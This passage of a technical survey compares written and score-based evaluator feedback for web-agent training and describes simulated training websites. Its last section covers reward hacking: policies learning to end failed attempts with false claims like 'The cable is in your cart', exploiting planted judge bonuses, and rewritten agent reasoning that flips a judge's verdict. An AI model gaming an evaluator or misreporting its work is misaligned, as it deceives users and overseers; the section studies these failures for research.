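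$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\;\|\;\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the task and the pages, $y_{<t}$ is what the agent has written so far, and $f$ is the message. Every token has its own target, so the policy gets far more detail than it would from a single score. But the loss doesn't measure whether the teacher's choices would have led to success.

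### Retrying after a failed attempt

For web agents, much of this work goes back to the 2024 paper by Pan and colleagues. In one version of their evaluator, a vision-language model reads the final screenshot. In another, one model describes the screenshot in words and a second judges the attempt from that description. On WebArena, they combined the evaluator with Reflexion, in which an agent writes a note about its failed attempt and reads it before trying again. This improved on the best earlier success rate by 29% in relative terms, but the text guided only the retries and was not used for training. On iOS, they trained the agent to imitate the attempts that the evaluator accepted, using only its verdicts. This produced the 75% relative gain mentioned earlier.

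A second attempt can succeed by luck, so an agent that retries whenever an evaluator reports failure would probably improve somewhat even if the evaluator's written feedback were useless. This makes it hard to tell how much the feedback contributes in any method that adds attempts.

Web-Shepherd writes a paragraph of feedback before it scores an action, which allows a rough comparison between text and scores. When GPT-4o-mini revised its actions using the feedback, its success rate on WebArena-Lite rose from 23.64% to 26.67% in one setting and 27.88% in another. These gains are only 5 and 7 tasks out of 165, and Kim and colleagues cite a contrary earlier finding. The same agent reached 32% to 35% when Web-Shepherd's scores were used to select among its proposed actions. Scores look more useful here, but selecting by score also used more compute because it sampled 20 actions at every step.

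### A critic that checks where the click will land

Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, compared text and scores more evenly. Their system, HiViG, uses an 8B critic that reads screenshots. Before each step, the critic gives the agent an updated short summary of what it has achieved so far. After the agent proposes an action, software draws a red X on the screenshot where the click would land. The critic identifies what is under the X, predicts what the click will do and grades the action "Good" or "Bad". If the grade is "Bad", the critic explains why, and the agent revises the action before executing it.

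The X is there because an agent's description of its click can be wrong. In the cable task, the agent might write that it is choosing the 2 m option while the click's coordinates fall on the 1 m option. A critic that relies on the description would approve the click, much as WebArbiter accepted the wrong button number in an earlier example. To discourage this, Lee and colleagues hid the agent's stated intention in 30% of the training examples on errors. When they left the intention visible in every example, success fell from 51.5% to 47.1% on a set of phone tasks but didn't change on web tasks. Without the X, success on web tasks fell from 25.3% to 20.8%.

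The critic's training data came from recorded attempts. A larger model changed correct actions into wrong ones, using a list of 12 kinds of error, and explained each error. With examples of progress summaries included, the training set had 52,000 examples. Training changed only the critic's weights and left the agents' weights the same.

The table gives success rates on WebArena-Lite-v2, a version of WebArena-Lite for agents that work from screenshots, followed by the average over web, phone and desktop tasks.

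| Evaluator | Feedback | Qwen3-VL-32B as the agent | Gemini 3 Flash as the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 13.0% / 31.0% | 30.5% / 41.4% |
| General 8B model, OpenCUA's prompt | Score | 14.9% / 32.4% | 29.9% / 41.0% |
| General 8B model, SE-WSM's prompt | Score | 11.7% / 29.7% | 30.5% / 40.9% |
| General 8B model, CGI's prompt | Text | 12.3% / 29.2% | 26.6% / 39.9% |
| General 32B model, CGI's prompt | Text | 16.9% / 32.5% | 29.9% / 41.2% |
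| GUI-Critic-R1, trained on phone tasks | Text | 13.6% / 32.4% | 22.1% / 36.1% |
| HiViG's 8B critic | Text | 25.3% / 38.3% | 45.5% / 50.4% |

In the three rows with the general 8B model, with the same model as evaluator and at most two proposals per step, text feedback did no better than scores on average. These results don't support Lee and colleagues' sensible argument that scores are of little use when every proposed action is bad. They reason that choosing the better of two wrong clicks still produces a wrong click, while an explanation could lead the agent to a third option.

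HiViG does far better than all of them, but its use of text is not the only difference. It was trained for the job, and there is no scoring model trained on the same data to compare it with. It also provides the progress summary, which accounts for much of the gain. With the summary alone, the two agents succeeded on 23.4% and 42.9% of the web tasks. Adding the criticism raised this to 25.3% and 45.5%. These percentages fit a set of 154 tasks, so the criticism added about three successes for one agent and four for the other. The criticism helped more when the agents had no summary, raising success to 21.4% and 35.1%.

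### Messages that a program can write

Useful text can also come from an ordinary program instead of a model. In OpenWebRL, a program records the page's address, the open tabs, the scroll position and the element under the pointer before each action, compares them with their values afterward, and writes the agent a message. For a click, it names the element and reports whether a new page or tab opened. For typing, it reports whether the field now contains something other than what the agent typed. For scrolling, it reports whether the page moved. The agent keeps all these messages in its prompt, even after the software discards older screenshots.

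Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the messages by comparing a policy trained with them to one trained without them. Both policies trained on attempts of up to 15 steps.

| Benchmark | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 70.1% | 64.9% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 65.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepShop | 63.3% | 56.7% |

Without the evaluator's written feedback, the agent completes about 24 fewer of the 300 tasks on Online-Mind2Web, and its success also falls on the other two benchmarks. The feedback therefore gives a large benefit, though it is easy to produce. The agent also receives it when working for a user. Removing the agent's own earlier reasoning from the prompt lowered success even more, by 14.6, 23.7 and 8.6 points on the three benchmarks.

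A program can report only what its rules cover. It could confirm that the agent clicked "Add to Cart", but it couldn't report that "the length filter was never applied", because its rules don't include the task's length requirement. Its messages also depend on how the shop built its page. If the button is an unlabelled box, the program will identify it only as a `<div>`.

Accurate messages can also mislead an agent. OpenWebRL's rule for clicks checks for a new page or tab, so if the shop adds the cable without opening one, the agent receives a message that no navigation followed. It might conclude that the click failed and add a second cable. Tayal and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of tool feedback, where the output is correct but the model misjudges the cause.

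### Reagent: a critique and a score together

Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, tested critiques and scores in one system. Their reward model reads a finished attempt, without the reference answer, and writes out its reasoning, a short critique and a score from 0 to 1. The team used it in three ways with an agent built on Qwen3-8B:

- Reagent-C puts the critique in the prompt for a second attempt, with no training.
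- Reagent-R trains the agent with GRPO on whether the answer was correct, plus 0.3 times the score.
- Reagent-U uses the same reward but also has the agent make a second attempt after reading the critique. GRPO then compares the first and second attempts at a question as one group.

If a correct answer earns 1 and the score has a weight of 0.3, a correct answer with a poor score of 0.2 gets 1.06 in total, while a wrong answer with an excellent score of 0.9 gets 0.27. The score can therefore separate better wrong answers from worse ones without outweighing correctness. In tests on two benchmarks, performance levelled off at score weights between 0.2 and 0.4 and declined slightly at 0.5.

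After training, Reagent-U answers questions without any critique. The table gives success rates on four of the 12 benchmarks.

| Version | GAIA (text only) | WebWalkerQA | xbench | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21.4% | 29.0% | 9.0% | 53.6% |
| Reagent-C | 25.2% | 35.5% | 15.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained on correctness alone | 34.0% | 43.5% | 32.0% | 61.6% |
| Reagent-R | 36.9% | 45.3% | 41.0% | 72.8% |
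| Reagent-U | 43.7% | 46.2% | 43.0% | 76.8% |

Reagent-U beats Reagent-R on 10 of the 12 benchmarks, ties on one and is slightly behind on the other. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to the critiques. But Reagent-U also trains on a second attempt for each first one, which doubles the number of attempts per question if the group size is the same. Some of its advantage could come from these extra attempts. Its lead is 6.8 points on GAIA, or about seven questions, but less than one point on WebWalkerQA.

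Reagent-U's training also differs from its later use. GRPO makes a good second attempt more likely when the critique is in the prompt, but the agent later has to work without one. In the cable task, this would teach the agent to apply the length filter after being told that it forgot, and the agent would have to generalise from that to applying the filter the first time. The pooled comparison helps a little, because a failed first attempt scores below a successful revision and so becomes less likely.

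These results may not carry over to tasks like the cable task. The agent doesn't click buttons or fill in forms. It has a search engine, a tool that fetches a page and answers a question about it, and tools for code, files, images and audio. Most of the web tasks are search and question answering, where the agent's answer can be compared with a reference. To critique a shopping attempt, the evaluator would have to identify what changed on the page, which is harder.

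### MulFeRL: feedback only when every attempt fails

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, use written feedback for exactly these groups. They developed the method for reasoning tasks and trained it on 4,000 mathematics problems, so it has not been shown to work for web agents. The loop has four steps:

1. The policy makes eight attempts at a problem, and a verifier marks each one right or wrong.
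2. If the results are mixed, GRPO trains on them as usual. If all eight are right, the system moves on.
3. If all eight are wrong, GPT-4o writes a message describing the main error and how to fix it. The policy makes eight new attempts with this message in a fixed place at the start of its reasoning.
4. If all the new attempts are wrong, the system tries one more round of feedback, then gives up on the problem without changing the policy.

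The policy therefore learns from a revision only if the verifier confirms that it made progress. If some of the new attempts are right, GRPO trains on that group. If all of them are right, GRPO again has nothing to compare, so the system pairs each success $y^+$ with a failure $y^-$ from the round before. For each pair, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\tau\big[s(y^+; c_{\text{new}}) - s(y^-; c_{\text{old}}) - \gamma\big]\Big)$$

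Here $s$ is the log ratio of the attempt's probability under the current policy to its probability under a frozen reference model, averaged over tokens. The two contexts, $c_{\text{new}}$ and $c_{\text{old}}$, differ in the feedback they contain. The parameter $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds, and $\gamma$ is an optional margin. The loss resembles DPO's, but DPO compares two responses to the same prompt.

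Li and colleagues tested the trained policies on eight mathematics, science and reasoning benchmarks without giving them feedback. Qwen3-4B averaged 50.34% before this training, 61.24% after ordinary GRPO and 68.36% after MulFeRL. They also varied the model that wrote the feedback and compared MulFeRL with three other methods. SDPO uses the teacher copy described above, Critique-GRPO trains on attempts revised after a critique, and RLTF-FM also trains the policy to predict the feedback.

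| Method | Feedback from Qwen3-1.7B | Feedback from untrained Qwen3-4B | Feedback from GPT-4o-mini | Feedback from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 57.86% | 60.06% | 60.84% | 61.51% |
| RLTF-FM | 58.42% | 59.74% | 62.36% | 62.78% |
| Critique-GRPO | 58.18% | 61.35% | 62.12% | 63.65% |
| MulFeRL | 61.32% | 65.62% | 66.84% | 68.36% |

With feedback from the smallest model, three of the methods scored about three points below GRPO, which uses no written feedback. MulFeRL only matched GRPO when it used the smallest model's feedback, even though it takes more compute to train.

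On a live website, this loop would need a much better verifier than most judges. A judge with many false positives, such as WebVoyager's judge on GPT-4o, would almost never mark all eight failed attempts as failures. The system would then rarely request feedback and would instead train on the false successes. The agent would also need an empty cart before each retry, which is easy to arrange in a simulated shop but not always in a real one.

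### Does the text add anything beyond the score?

Written feedback should sometimes help an agent when scores alone do not. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 1% of the time. Eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time, and their scores will be no help. If a message from the evaluator raises the success rate to 30%, the agent has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in eight retries. Without the message, it would need about 280 attempts for the same chance. But if the agent already succeeds 20% of the time, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in eight ordinary attempts, so the message saves far fewer attempts. Many judges already write reasons before their verdicts, so retrying the task usually adds more work than writing the feedback.

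A fair test would give every version of the agent the same compute and change only the feedback. The comparison by Lee and colleagues comes closest. It used the same general 8B model and the same limit on proposals for each version, and it found no average benefit from text feedback. The compute was still not quite equal. On the web tasks, steps took an average of 21.5 seconds with text, and 31.8 and 41.7 with the two scoring prompts. The study also changed only what the agents read while working, so it doesn't show how text would affect training.

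In the training studies, Fan and colleagues compare a score with a score plus text, but the version with text also gets extra attempts. Li and colleagues provide better evidence that the text matters. With the same limit on retries, MulFeRL scored seven points higher with feedback from GPT-4o than with feedback from the 1.7B model. Some of that gain may come from GPT-4o's own knowledge, but MulFeRL also scored 4.4 points above GRPO with feedback from the untrained 4B model. None of these comparisons includes a version that makes the same retries after being told only that it failed, which would separate the value of the explanation from the value of trying again.

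OpenWebRL's ablation shows that reports of what the browser did help an agent trained on outcome scores and add little compute per step. It doesn't compare those reports with a score, or with a model's explanation of the same action.

For web agents that click and type, none of these studies shows that training on an evaluator's explanations works better than training on its scores at equal compute. An advantage is plausible on tasks where every attempt fails. On tasks the agent sometimes completes, it makes sense to have the agent make more attempts first.

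### What a wrong explanation does

An evaluator can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose the cart contains the right 2 m cable and an unwanted warranty, but the evaluator misreads the page and again writes that the cable is 1 m. The attempt did fail, so a score of 0 is correct and the mistaken reason does no harm.

If the evaluator's mistaken feedback goes into the next prompt, the agent may replace the correct cable and leave the unwanted warranty in the cart. The agent's weights don't change, so the damage normally ends with that attempt. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash completed about 13 fewer of the 154 web tasks with GUI-Critic-R1's advice than with no advice.

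When the developer trains on corrected attempts, a separate verifier can reject the revised cart because it still contains the warranty. The bad message then wastes compute but doesn't change the policy. The same evaluator shouldn't both write the message and approve the revision, because it might accept the new cart just because the agent followed the message. The simple form of the teacher copy described above has no such safeguard, so if the message makes the teacher favour a different cable, the policy learns to favour it too.

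The results with the 1.7B feedback model only partly fit this explanation. SDPO, the teacher method, scored lowest, but the other two methods that scored below GRPO beat SDPO by less than a point. Li and colleagues also didn't measure how often the feedback was wrong, so some of it may have been vague rather than false. AgentRewardBench doesn't measure how often web evaluators' written feedback is wrong either, because it checks their verdicts against human labels but doesn't grade their reasons.

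Using the agent's own model as the critic requires few extra resources, but Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the agent's blind spots. With feedback from the untrained 4B model, SDPO and RLTF-FM scored slightly below GRPO, and Critique-GRPO was almost level with it. MulFeRL still gained 4.4 points, perhaps because it collected feedback only when every attempt had failed and trained on the result only when the verifier found a correct answer.

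## Training on simulated websites

An agent that clicks "Buy now" by mistake while practising on a live shop places a real order. On a simulated website the same click does no harm, and the developer can reset the site, run many copies of it and read its database. The developer can also define success while building the site instead of inferring it later from screenshots. WebStep, described earlier, uses self-hosted sites of this kind to diagnose agents, and several teams now use simulated sites to train them.

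Most simulated websites are executable, meaning that a program stores the site's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, and updates it by fixed rules. A developer can therefore check the true outcome of an agent's actions in the stored state. A world model can also simulate a website by generating the next page as text, but there is no stored state behind that text, so only the page itself can be judged.

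### The cable task as a state machine

A finite state machine is a set of states with rules for which action leads from one state to another. *AutoWebWorld* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) represents each state of a website as $s = (p, \sigma)$, where $p$ is the current page and $\sigma$ is its signature, a set of variables such as the search text, the filters and the cart's contents. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which update the variables. If a precondition fails, the simplest rule is that nothing changes.

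One route through the cable task needs six states:

| State | Page | What the signature records | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Home | Empty cart | Search for "usb-c cable" |
| 1 | Results | The search text | Filter by colour |
| 2 | Results | The same, colour = black | Sort by price |
| 3 | Results | The same, sort = price, ascending | Open product 8841 |
| 4 | Product | Item = 8841 | Add to cart |
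| 5 | Cart | Cart = one unit of 8841, no warranty | None (goal) |

If the shop also has a database, one query can test for the goal:

```python
rows = db.query("SELECT sku, quantity, warranty FROM cart_items")
success = rows == [(8841, 1, None)]
```

This test fails an agent that chose the 1.8 m cable, a white cable, two units or a warranty. It also fails an agent whose click changed the counter on the page but not the cart. It accepts any sequence of actions that produces the right cart, and a confident but false report from the agent can't affect the result.

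But the test gives the wrong verdict, or misses a mistake, in cases like these:

- The shop stores warranties in a separate table, so the query never returns them.
- The agent signs the user up for a newsletter on the way.
- The agent picks 8841 by luck, without checking its length or comparing prices.
- The cart is right, but the agent tells the user that the cable is 3 m long.
- Another black 2 m cable also costs $7.49, and the agent chooses that one.

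Once developers think of these mistakes, they can write additional tests for most of them. The state machine is more limiting because it restricts which mistakes the agent can make in the simulation. Wu and colleagues include only variables that affect success or what the agent can reach later, because irrelevant ones multiply the number of states. If the designer leaves out warranties, the agent can't make the warranty mistake in the simulated shop, so it gets no practice at avoiding it.

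### AutoWebWorld's search for solutions

AutoWebWorld produces its training data in five steps:

1. GPT-5.1 writes a state machine from a theme and the name of a reference site. Another GPT-5.1 agent checks it, for instance for goal pages that no route reaches, and a third revises it until it passes.
2. Gemini 3 Pro turns the machine into a working website and gives each control the identifier that the machine lists for it.
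3. A program searches the machine breadth-first. It tries every sequence of one action, then every sequence of two, and so on, skipping states it has already visited. The first path it finds to a goal is therefore a shortest one.
4. Browser software replays each path on the website as clicks and typing, and discards the path if any step fails.
5. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes an instruction to fit the finished path.

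Replaying a path shows that its steps work on the website, but not that the instruction written afterwards describes them correctly. If DeepSeek left the word "black" out of the instruction, the agent would learn to apply a colour filter that the user never asked for.

Unlike the agent, the search is also given the target, product 8841, so its shortest path would open that product straight from the unsorted results. An agent trained on this path would learn to choose a cable without comparing prices. Preconditions can block some shortcuts. For example, AutoWebWorld requires a size and colour before an item goes into the cart. But real shops don't require customers to sort by price first, so the designer would have to add that rule just for training.

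The team built 29 sites and collected 11,663 paths for about $447, or $0.04 per path. Building the sites cost $109. The largest expense was $272 for using Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the reasoning behind each step.

Wu and colleagues kept one path for each task, leaving 1,215 paths, and added examples of locating controls on a page. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on about 16,000 single steps, using rewards based partly on where the model clicked. They seem to have used the state machines mainly to select correct examples, not to score the policy's complete attempts.

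### Copies of real sites with their own databases

Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, build copies of real websites from screenshots. A coding agent running on GPT-5.2 writes the pages, the server code, a database and a library of Python functions for reading that database. It then tests the copy in a browser and fixes the bugs it finds. Building a site and its tasks costs $3.60 and takes 83.5 minutes on average.

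A language model writes about 50 tasks per site, each with a program that tests whether the task is possible and determines how to score it. One task on a copy of an apartment site asks for the first listing in Columbus, Ohio, when sorted by price. The program requests the sorted listings through the library and takes the first, "Reed-Hill Apartments", as the expected answer. A rule checks whether the agent's answer contains that name. Like WebArena's string checks, this rule can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

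The expected answer also depends on code that the coding agent wrote. If the library sorted prices as text, $1,000 would come before $900, and the program would reject every agent that found the cheapest apartment.

Four graduate students examined a sample of 30 instances, with two students reviewing each. They judged 90% of the tasks possible but only 76% of the checking programs correct. Because the sample was small, the 95% interval for the second figure is wide, roughly 59% to 88%. The most common fault was that resetting a site filled its database with new random data while the expected answer stayed the same. This fault probably causes more correct answers to be rejected than wrong ones to be accepted, since an agent's mistake is unlikely to match the outdated answer. Chae and colleagues found that rerunning the program reliably detects and fixes the fault.

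They argue that these programs remain a better foundation than a judge, because their verdicts are repeatable and anyone can inspect the rule. Inspection is useful because it lets a developer find the broken line and correct it. Repeatability is less reassuring, because a program with the wrong answer rejects the right one every time. The 76% is also below the 85.7% agreement with people that WebJudge reached on live sites, although the tasks were different.

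The collection has 149 sites and 7,400 tasks. In an analysis of 136 sites, construction failed for 39, most often because of incomplete setup such as missing start-up scripts. The main experiments used 97 sites for training. Chae and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B with filtered behaviour cloning, using their programs as the evaluator.

### Repairing a site before training on it

A generated site can look convincing even when its tasks are impossible to complete. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* reports an average of 12.4 defects per site across 500 raw sites, and an agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks. One task was to order a wireless mouse for under $30. The mouse cost $24.99 in the product list but $34.99 on its own page. The "Add to cart" button changed the page but not the stored cart, and no button could place an order, so training would have recorded a failure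 whatever the agent did.

The team repairs each site before training. Programs look for broken links and invalid database fields, while four GPT-4 agents check the structure, the content, consistency between pages and whether each task can be completed. Software ranks the defects by severity and by how much else depends on them, repairs the highest-ranked one that is ready, and rechecks the affected pages. For the mouse, the software copied the database price of $24.99 to every page, connected the button to the cart and added a way to place the order.

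Repair cut the defects to 3.3 per site and raised the share of tasks that could be completed to 94.8%. Because the repair loop itself uses this measure, the team also checked the share in two other ways. A separately written search program gave 92.9%, and replaying a sample of 240 tasks by hand gave 91.7%. These checks make it unlikely that the improvement only reflects errors the loop fails to detect. They test whether some route satisfies a task's stated condition, but not whether that condition matches the instruction.

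Each control that may alter stored data has a marker listing when the control works, which database fields it may read and which it may write. For example, the marker for an "Add to Cart" button might allow changes to the cart but not to the user's address. Scrolling, menus and ordinary navigation follow fixed rules. When the agent uses a marked control, a language model proposes the database change, and software rejects any proposal outside the marker's limits. Without that validation, the share of updates that broke the site's rules rose from 2.8% to 14.3%.

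Software turns each task's success criterion into smaller tests on the site's state, and their weighted average is the progress score $\Psi$. The reward for a step is

$$r_k = \mathbf{1}[\text{task done}] + 0.5\,\big(\Psi(s_{k+1}) - \Psi(s_k)\big) - 0.2\,\epsilon_k - 0.01$$

Here $\epsilon_k$ is 1 if the site rejected a database change and 0 otherwise. The final 0.01 is a small charge for every step.

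Suppose the cable task has two equally weighted progress tests. One checks whether the agent has opened product 8841's page, and the other checks whether the cart contains 8841. Opening the page earns a reward of $0.25 - 0.01 = 0.24$. Adding the cable correctly passes the second test and completes the task, which earns 1.24. If the agent adds the cable with a warranty, it gets 0.24 for that step, then 0.99 when it removes the warranty. A pointless scroll gets $-0.01$. As with the rewards for changes in score described earlier, the agent gains nothing by adding and removing the cable repeatedly.

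With these rewards, a policy of fewer than 10 million parameters, using proximal policy optimisation, succeeded on 58.7% of tasks on synthetic sites it hadn't been trained on. Without the progress term, it succeeded on 42.6%. Removing the agent that checks whether tasks are possible lowered success to 38.5%, so broken tasks lowered success at least as much as the lack of a progress term.

### DynaWeb's imagined pages

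*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent using a world model in place of an executable website. Other researchers used world models to compare candidate actions while an agent worked. The world model in *DynaWeb* is GPT-oss-120b, fine-tuned on recorded web interactions. Given the current accessibility tree and an action, it describes what will change and then generates the next tree.

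The policy is an 8B Llama agent that had already learned from recorded attempts. It acts on the predicted tree, receives another prediction, and continues for up to five steps, although the paper's list of settings gives a maximum of ten. Imagined attempts start from random points in recorded ones, so the policy also practises the later stages of tasks. Real expert attempts from the recordings replace half of the imagined ones.

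At the end of an imagined attempt, a model gives a score of 1 if it judges the task complete and 0 if not. Ding and colleagues call this "model-based self-assessment" but don't name the model or give its prompt. Their introduction describes the world model as the source of the feedback. If so, the same model simulates the website and judges whether the task was completed.

Prediction errors can make the reward wrong even if the scoring is perfect. In the earlier example of a shop that has just sold its last cable, the world model would still generate a cart page containing the cable. The scorer would correctly judge that the page shows a success, because the page contains no sign of the error.

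The world model's prompt also includes the user's objective, which could make the model more likely to generate a page containing the made-up item the agent is looking for, such as a black 2 m cable at the top of the results. The published ablations don't test for this.

Ding and colleagues measured how accurate the predictions are. When an action changes only part of the page, the description matches the real change 97% of the time. About 36% of actions load a substantially different page, and a GPT-5 judge rated around 12% of the predictions for these completely wrong. Counting only those failures and the 3% of mismatched local changes, about 6% of steps are predicted wrongly. If errors were independent, 27% of five-step attempts and 47% of ten-step attempts would contain at least one wrong prediction. The actual rates may be higher, because each prediction builds on the one before.

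In ablations, training worked best with imagined attempts of four or five steps. Policies trained only on imagined attempts tended to end up worse than they started. Making about 40% of the data real gave a large improvement, and adding more real data helped little. Using GPT-oss-120b without fine-tuning as the world model lowered success on WebArena from 31.0% to 20.9%. Nothing else changed in that comparison, so it is good evidence that accurate predictions matter.

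### Results on other websites

The table gives success rates on sites that were not part of the simulation. For *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, the baseline is the same small policy trained on unrepaired sites. For the other papers, the baseline is the agent before training on simulated sites.

| Method | Agent | Test | Comparison | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoWebWorld | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | WebVoyager, 9 live sites | 5.6% | 27.4% |
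| Recreated websites | Qwen3-4B | Online-Mind2Web, 220 live tasks | 13.2% | 20.5% |
| Recreated websites | Llama-3.2-3B | Online-Mind2Web, 220 live tasks | 11.4% | 24.6% |
| Recreated websites | Qwen3-4B | WebArena-Lite | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| Recreated websites | Llama-3.2-3B | WebArena-Lite | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* | Under 10M parameters | WebArena, 180 tasks | 12.4% | 18.6% |
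| *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* | Under 10M parameters | WebShop | 29.6% | 43.8% |
| DynaWeb | Llama-3.1-8B | WebArena | 15.8% | 31.0% |
| DynaWeb | Llama-3.1-8B | WebVoyager, live sites | 28.9% | 38.7% |

Every agent improved, so some of what these policies learn carries over, but it is less clear how much of that is skill at using websites. AutoWebWorld's WebVoyager score was 3.9% after training on 8 examples, 17.6% after 256, 19.1% after 1,024 and 27.4% after 16,253. More than half of the total gain came by 256 examples, which suggests that the model was partly learning how to format its actions. The later gain suggests that it also learned something beyond the format, since a model that only needed the format would have stopped improving.

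Wu and colleagues report that their 7B agent completed 97 of 353 WebVoyager tasks, the most of any agent they tested. The runner-up, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 94, so the two are effectively level. UI-TARS wasn't trained on this data, and matching it with only 16,000 training steps is still a good result.

Training on recreated websites can also work about as well as training on recorded data from real ones. Llama reached 24.1% on Online-Mind2Web after training on a large collection of existing web-agent data, almost the same as after training on the recreated websites, even though the collection includes data from Mind2Web. Training on the same collection made Qwen slightly worse, which Chae and colleagues attribute to inconsistent reasoning and action formats.

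In another experiment, Chae and colleagues copied WebArena's own sites and trained an agent repeatedly on one copy at a time. It improved more than an agent trained with PAE, a method that trains agents on the original sites and uses a vision-language model to judge their attempts. This is encouraging for simulation, because training on copies instead of the original sites is a disadvantage. But the two methods also used different tasks and evaluators, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the copies.

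The live-site results again depend on learned evaluators. Gemini 3 Flash scored AutoWebWorld's tests, and WebJudge-7B scored those for the recreated websites. WebJudge-7B's precision on AgentRewardBench was about 76%, and it is probably lower for agents as weak as these. DynaWeb's live result is also uncertain, because its main comparison gives 38.7% but an ablation gives 35.4% for what appears to be the same agent. The lower figure would cut the gain from 9.8 points to 6.5.

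*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* does not include a test on live websites. Its gains were largest on two simulated benchmarks, WebShop and MiniWoB++, and success on MiniWoB++ rose from 38.9% to 55.4%. The paper notes that both benchmarks resemble its training sites more closely than WebArena does.

### When an evaluator still has to read the page

A correct database test checks the contents of a cart better than any judge described so far. Making the test correct is hard, because any mistakes the generator makes become part of the definition of success.

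Data on an invented site can't be wrong about the outside world. If the database lists the mouse at $24.99, that is its price. The data can only conflict with other pages or with the instruction, and repair can remove many of the conflicts between pages. A copy of a real site can also differ from its original. If the real shop offers a warranty after each click on "Add to Cart" and the copy doesn't, an agent can master the copy and then accept the warranty on its first live task. Chae and colleagues argue that simulations of websites are much closer to reality than simulations of robots, provided the copy faithfully reproduces the original's functions. In their human check, search worked 81% of the time and filters 88%, so copies often don't meet that condition for two functions the cable task needs.

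Some tasks also have results that a database query can't check. If an agent writes to a shop to complain about a faulty cable, a query can confirm that the message went to the right address, but a judge or reward model has to check that it describes the fault accurately. A judge or reward model is also needed to assess an agent's final report to the user and to check that a generated instruction matches its test, unless people do that work. A developer could use a query to check the cart and a learned evaluator to check the text.

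A learned evaluator is also necessary once training moves to live sites. Simulated sites could help train one, because they reveal the true outcome of every attempt. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* compared its progress scores with those of a language model that read only the pages. The language model gave too much credit when a page looked right but the stored data were wrong. A developer could train a reward model on thousands of such cases, but the model could learn to recognise only errors that leave some trace on the page.

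## How agents exploit an evaluator's errors

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises an evaluator's score without doing the task. A policy learns to repeat whatever a judge wrongly rewards, and a single error can start this. Suppose eight attempts at the cable task all leave the cart empty. Seven agents report this, but the eighth writes "The cable is in your cart", and a judge that relies on final answers passes it. GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38.

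A judge's rare error can become common when an agent learns to exploit it. If 2% of failed attempts end with a particular false sentence and the judge accepts half of those, the sentence adds one percentage point to the false positive rate, which a test on early attempts could easily miss. Once every failed attempt ends with the sentence, the judge passes half of all failures.

### Which errors training finds first

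Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's errors a policy would exploit. They multiply how often the policy produces a behaviour before training, $\hat{p}$, by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With $N$ attempts per training step, the behaviour earns on average

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

false rewards per step. With 256 attempts, the false sentence above would earn about 2.6. A string of symbols that the judge always accepts, but that the policy writes once in 10,000 attempts, would earn 0.03. Training should therefore find the sentence first, although the symbols fool the judge more reliably.

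The experiments used mathematics problems, not web tasks. Each run used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the verdicts of one of seven judges, while a hidden program checked whether the answers were actually correct. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false positive rate in only six. Policies exploited judges only on hard problems, where a false positive is often the only reward in its group of sampled answers.

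A more accurate judge wasn't necessarily harder to exploit. One judge that was 97.9% accurate was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, which was 93.3% accurate, was exploited in one.

The main limitation is that Lyu and colleagues had to teach the policy the bad patterns first. Before that, only 19 of its 174,760 responses contained any of them, and control runs without this preparation showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Web agents may not need to be taught to make false claims, because they routinely finish by reporting what they did.

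In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026; not the OSWorld-Pro team) planted errors in the judge. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They then trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following or health questions, not web tasks. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478.

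The policy exploited a feature sooner if it already tended to appear in good responses. On instruction-following, it began exploiting the favoured words around step 116 and self-praise, which was more common in poor responses, around step 478. This suggests that exploitation could start early on the cable task, because a successful agent would also finish with "The cable is in your cart." Training on real successes makes the agent write that sentence more often, and in some of those additional cases it will be false.

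The model scored 42.8 on the health benchmark before training. It scored 47.4 after training without the planted bonus for self-praise, and 36.1 after training with it.

### False claims of success

The best evidence on web tasks comes from *Gaming the Judge* (2026), which tests how much an agent's stated reasoning affects a judge's verdict. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the agent's reasoning in 800 web trajectories, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. In one case, the user wanted a hotel package starting on March 30, but the agent clicked March 31. Claude rewrote the reasoning to say that the site had confirmed March 30, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, changed its verdict from failure to success.

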